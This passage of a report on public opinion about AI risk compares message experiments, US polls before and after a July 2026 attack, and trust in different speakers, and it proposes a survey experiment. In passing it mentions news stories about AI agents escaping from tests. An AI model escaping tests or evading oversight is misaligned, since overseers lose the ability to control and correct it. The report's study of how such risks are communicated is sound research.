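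Support for one policy may not carry over to another, either. A parent moved by a story about chatbots and teenagers might want age checks but have no opinion on whether governments should inspect the training of the most advanced models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for broader rules, but they did not test this.

### Believing, worrying, supporting and acting

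The experiments seem to disagree mainly because they measured different things.

| Experiment | What differed between participants or messages | Sample | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zurich | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | More than 10,000 people in the US and Britain | Concern about future and present risks | Catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms |
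| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on six themes | 1,063 Americans | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest |
| Field | Short texts, three of them warnings | 111 AI experts, of whom 87 continued past the reading | Opinions about AI risk | Opinions barely changed |

The Zurich study compared people who saw a catastrophic headline with people who saw other headlines. The message test compared a warning about extinction with warnings about jobs and children. A warning can therefore raise concern more than other headlines do and still rank last among warnings. Field's participants were AI experts, many of whom had probably already formed opinions that a five-minute text was less likely to change.

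Believing in a risk, worrying about it, supporting regulation and taking action are also separate things. A nurse might believe that AI could one day cause a catastrophe but worry more about software replacing her colleagues. She might tell a pollster that she supports strict rules but never write to a politician about them. An article could change one of these four responses without changing the others.

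Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Messages about jobs scored highest for motivating political action, yet focus group participants seldom saw AI's threat to their work as a political matter. They cared deeply about their work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

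### Public concern before and after the attack

If alarming coverage made people much more concerned about AI, polls taken after July 2026 might show it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The poll came two months after the Hugging Face attack and less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

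Concern was already high before the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. Months of stories about escaped agents and human extinction appear to have barely changed the level of concern.

The polls can't establish that, because they didn't ask the same question in the same way. Pew reported 16 percent of people as "not sure", and the three answers in Labow's report leave only about 3 percent unaccounted for. Among people who gave an opinion about the pace, the share who thought it too fast was

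63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 75 percent in February, and

64 ÷ (64 + 25 + 8) = 66 percent in September.

Calculated this way, concern seems to have fallen, but more likely some people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" in the later poll. To measure the effect of the summer's news, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question before and after it, ideally to the same people.

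Asking people about the pace of AI development is also a poor way to measure how serious they think a risk is. Somebody may want AI to slow down because of jobs, electricity use or chatbots in schools, without thinking about extinction. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It also found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew worse, so rising use doesn't mean people have stopped worrying.

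The partisan gap in concern about AI may have grown. In YouGov's poll from late May and early June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, according to Labow, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. Differences between the polls could explain part of that change, but a 22-point gap would be a warning to anyone who wants to speak to the whole country, because people who come to associate concern about AI with one party may stop listening to the evidence.

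Pollsters frame issues too. The headline of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included another of the September findings, that eight in ten people want AI kept under human control. The poll had asked how important this should be as a government priority, and few people would call it unimportant when the question mentions no tradeoff. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Voters who wanted both had to pick one. Both results show broad support for caution, but neither shows how much people would give up for it in benefits such as cheaper services or a faster route to new medicines.

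### Whether the speaker matters

A warning may also seem more or less serious depending on who gives it. Surveys suggest that the public is less inclined to trust people who work for AI companies. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Far more respondents to the Swiss citizens' assembly questionnaire had high trust in universities than in technology companies. The two surveys covered developers and institutions, so they don't show how much people trust an individual scientist, especially one like Coxon who has just resigned in protest.

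Politicians also have limited public trust on AI. In the September poll, 39 percent of Americans trusted neither main party to handle AI well, and only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of it. The government may therefore struggle to correct a misleading story, even when it has the facts right.

People can trust a group to manage AI without believing what it says about AI, so polls about oversight don't reliably show whom they would believe in a television interview. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee the technology, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry came first, although many people doubt that AI developers care about the public. Some who chose it may have thought that nobody else understood AI well enough.

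People may take their views from well-informed members of their own communities rather than from national figures. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on elections from the 1940s, which found that such people were the main influence on voters. Later studies found the same pattern in several countries, and online personalities now play a similar role. If the pattern holds for AI, a teacher or a union representative who has read a good explanation might persuade more people than either Geoffrey Hinton or a reliability engineer. AI scientists and risk specialists would then influence the public mostly by giving such people accurate information to pass on.

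To test whether the speaker matters, an experiment has to change the speaker and keep the message the same. Field's study changed both. Besides Stuart Russell's text, it used a warning by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wrote mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Even a large difference between the groups could therefore have come from either the author or the argument. The Zurich experiments and the message test varied the message's subject, so they can't show whether an audience would more readily believe an AI scientist or a risk specialist.

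Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing five groups the same paragraph about AI agents escaping from tests. For four of the groups, they would attribute it to an AI company's scientist, a university AI scientist, a safety engineer or a journalist, and for the fifth they would leave it unsigned. They would then ask participants about belief, worry, support for regulation and willingness to act, and check whether they had understood the paragraph. If 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of another found it convincing, researchers would need about 1,560 people per group, or 7,800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

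Testing only one paragraph might still give a misleading answer, because people may trust different professions on different subjects. They might believe an AI scientist about what a model did in a test and a safety engineer about how likely a similar failure is elsewhere. Researchers could check this by showing five more groups a second paragraph about probability, with the same four attributions and an unsigned version. That would double the sample to about 15,600 people.
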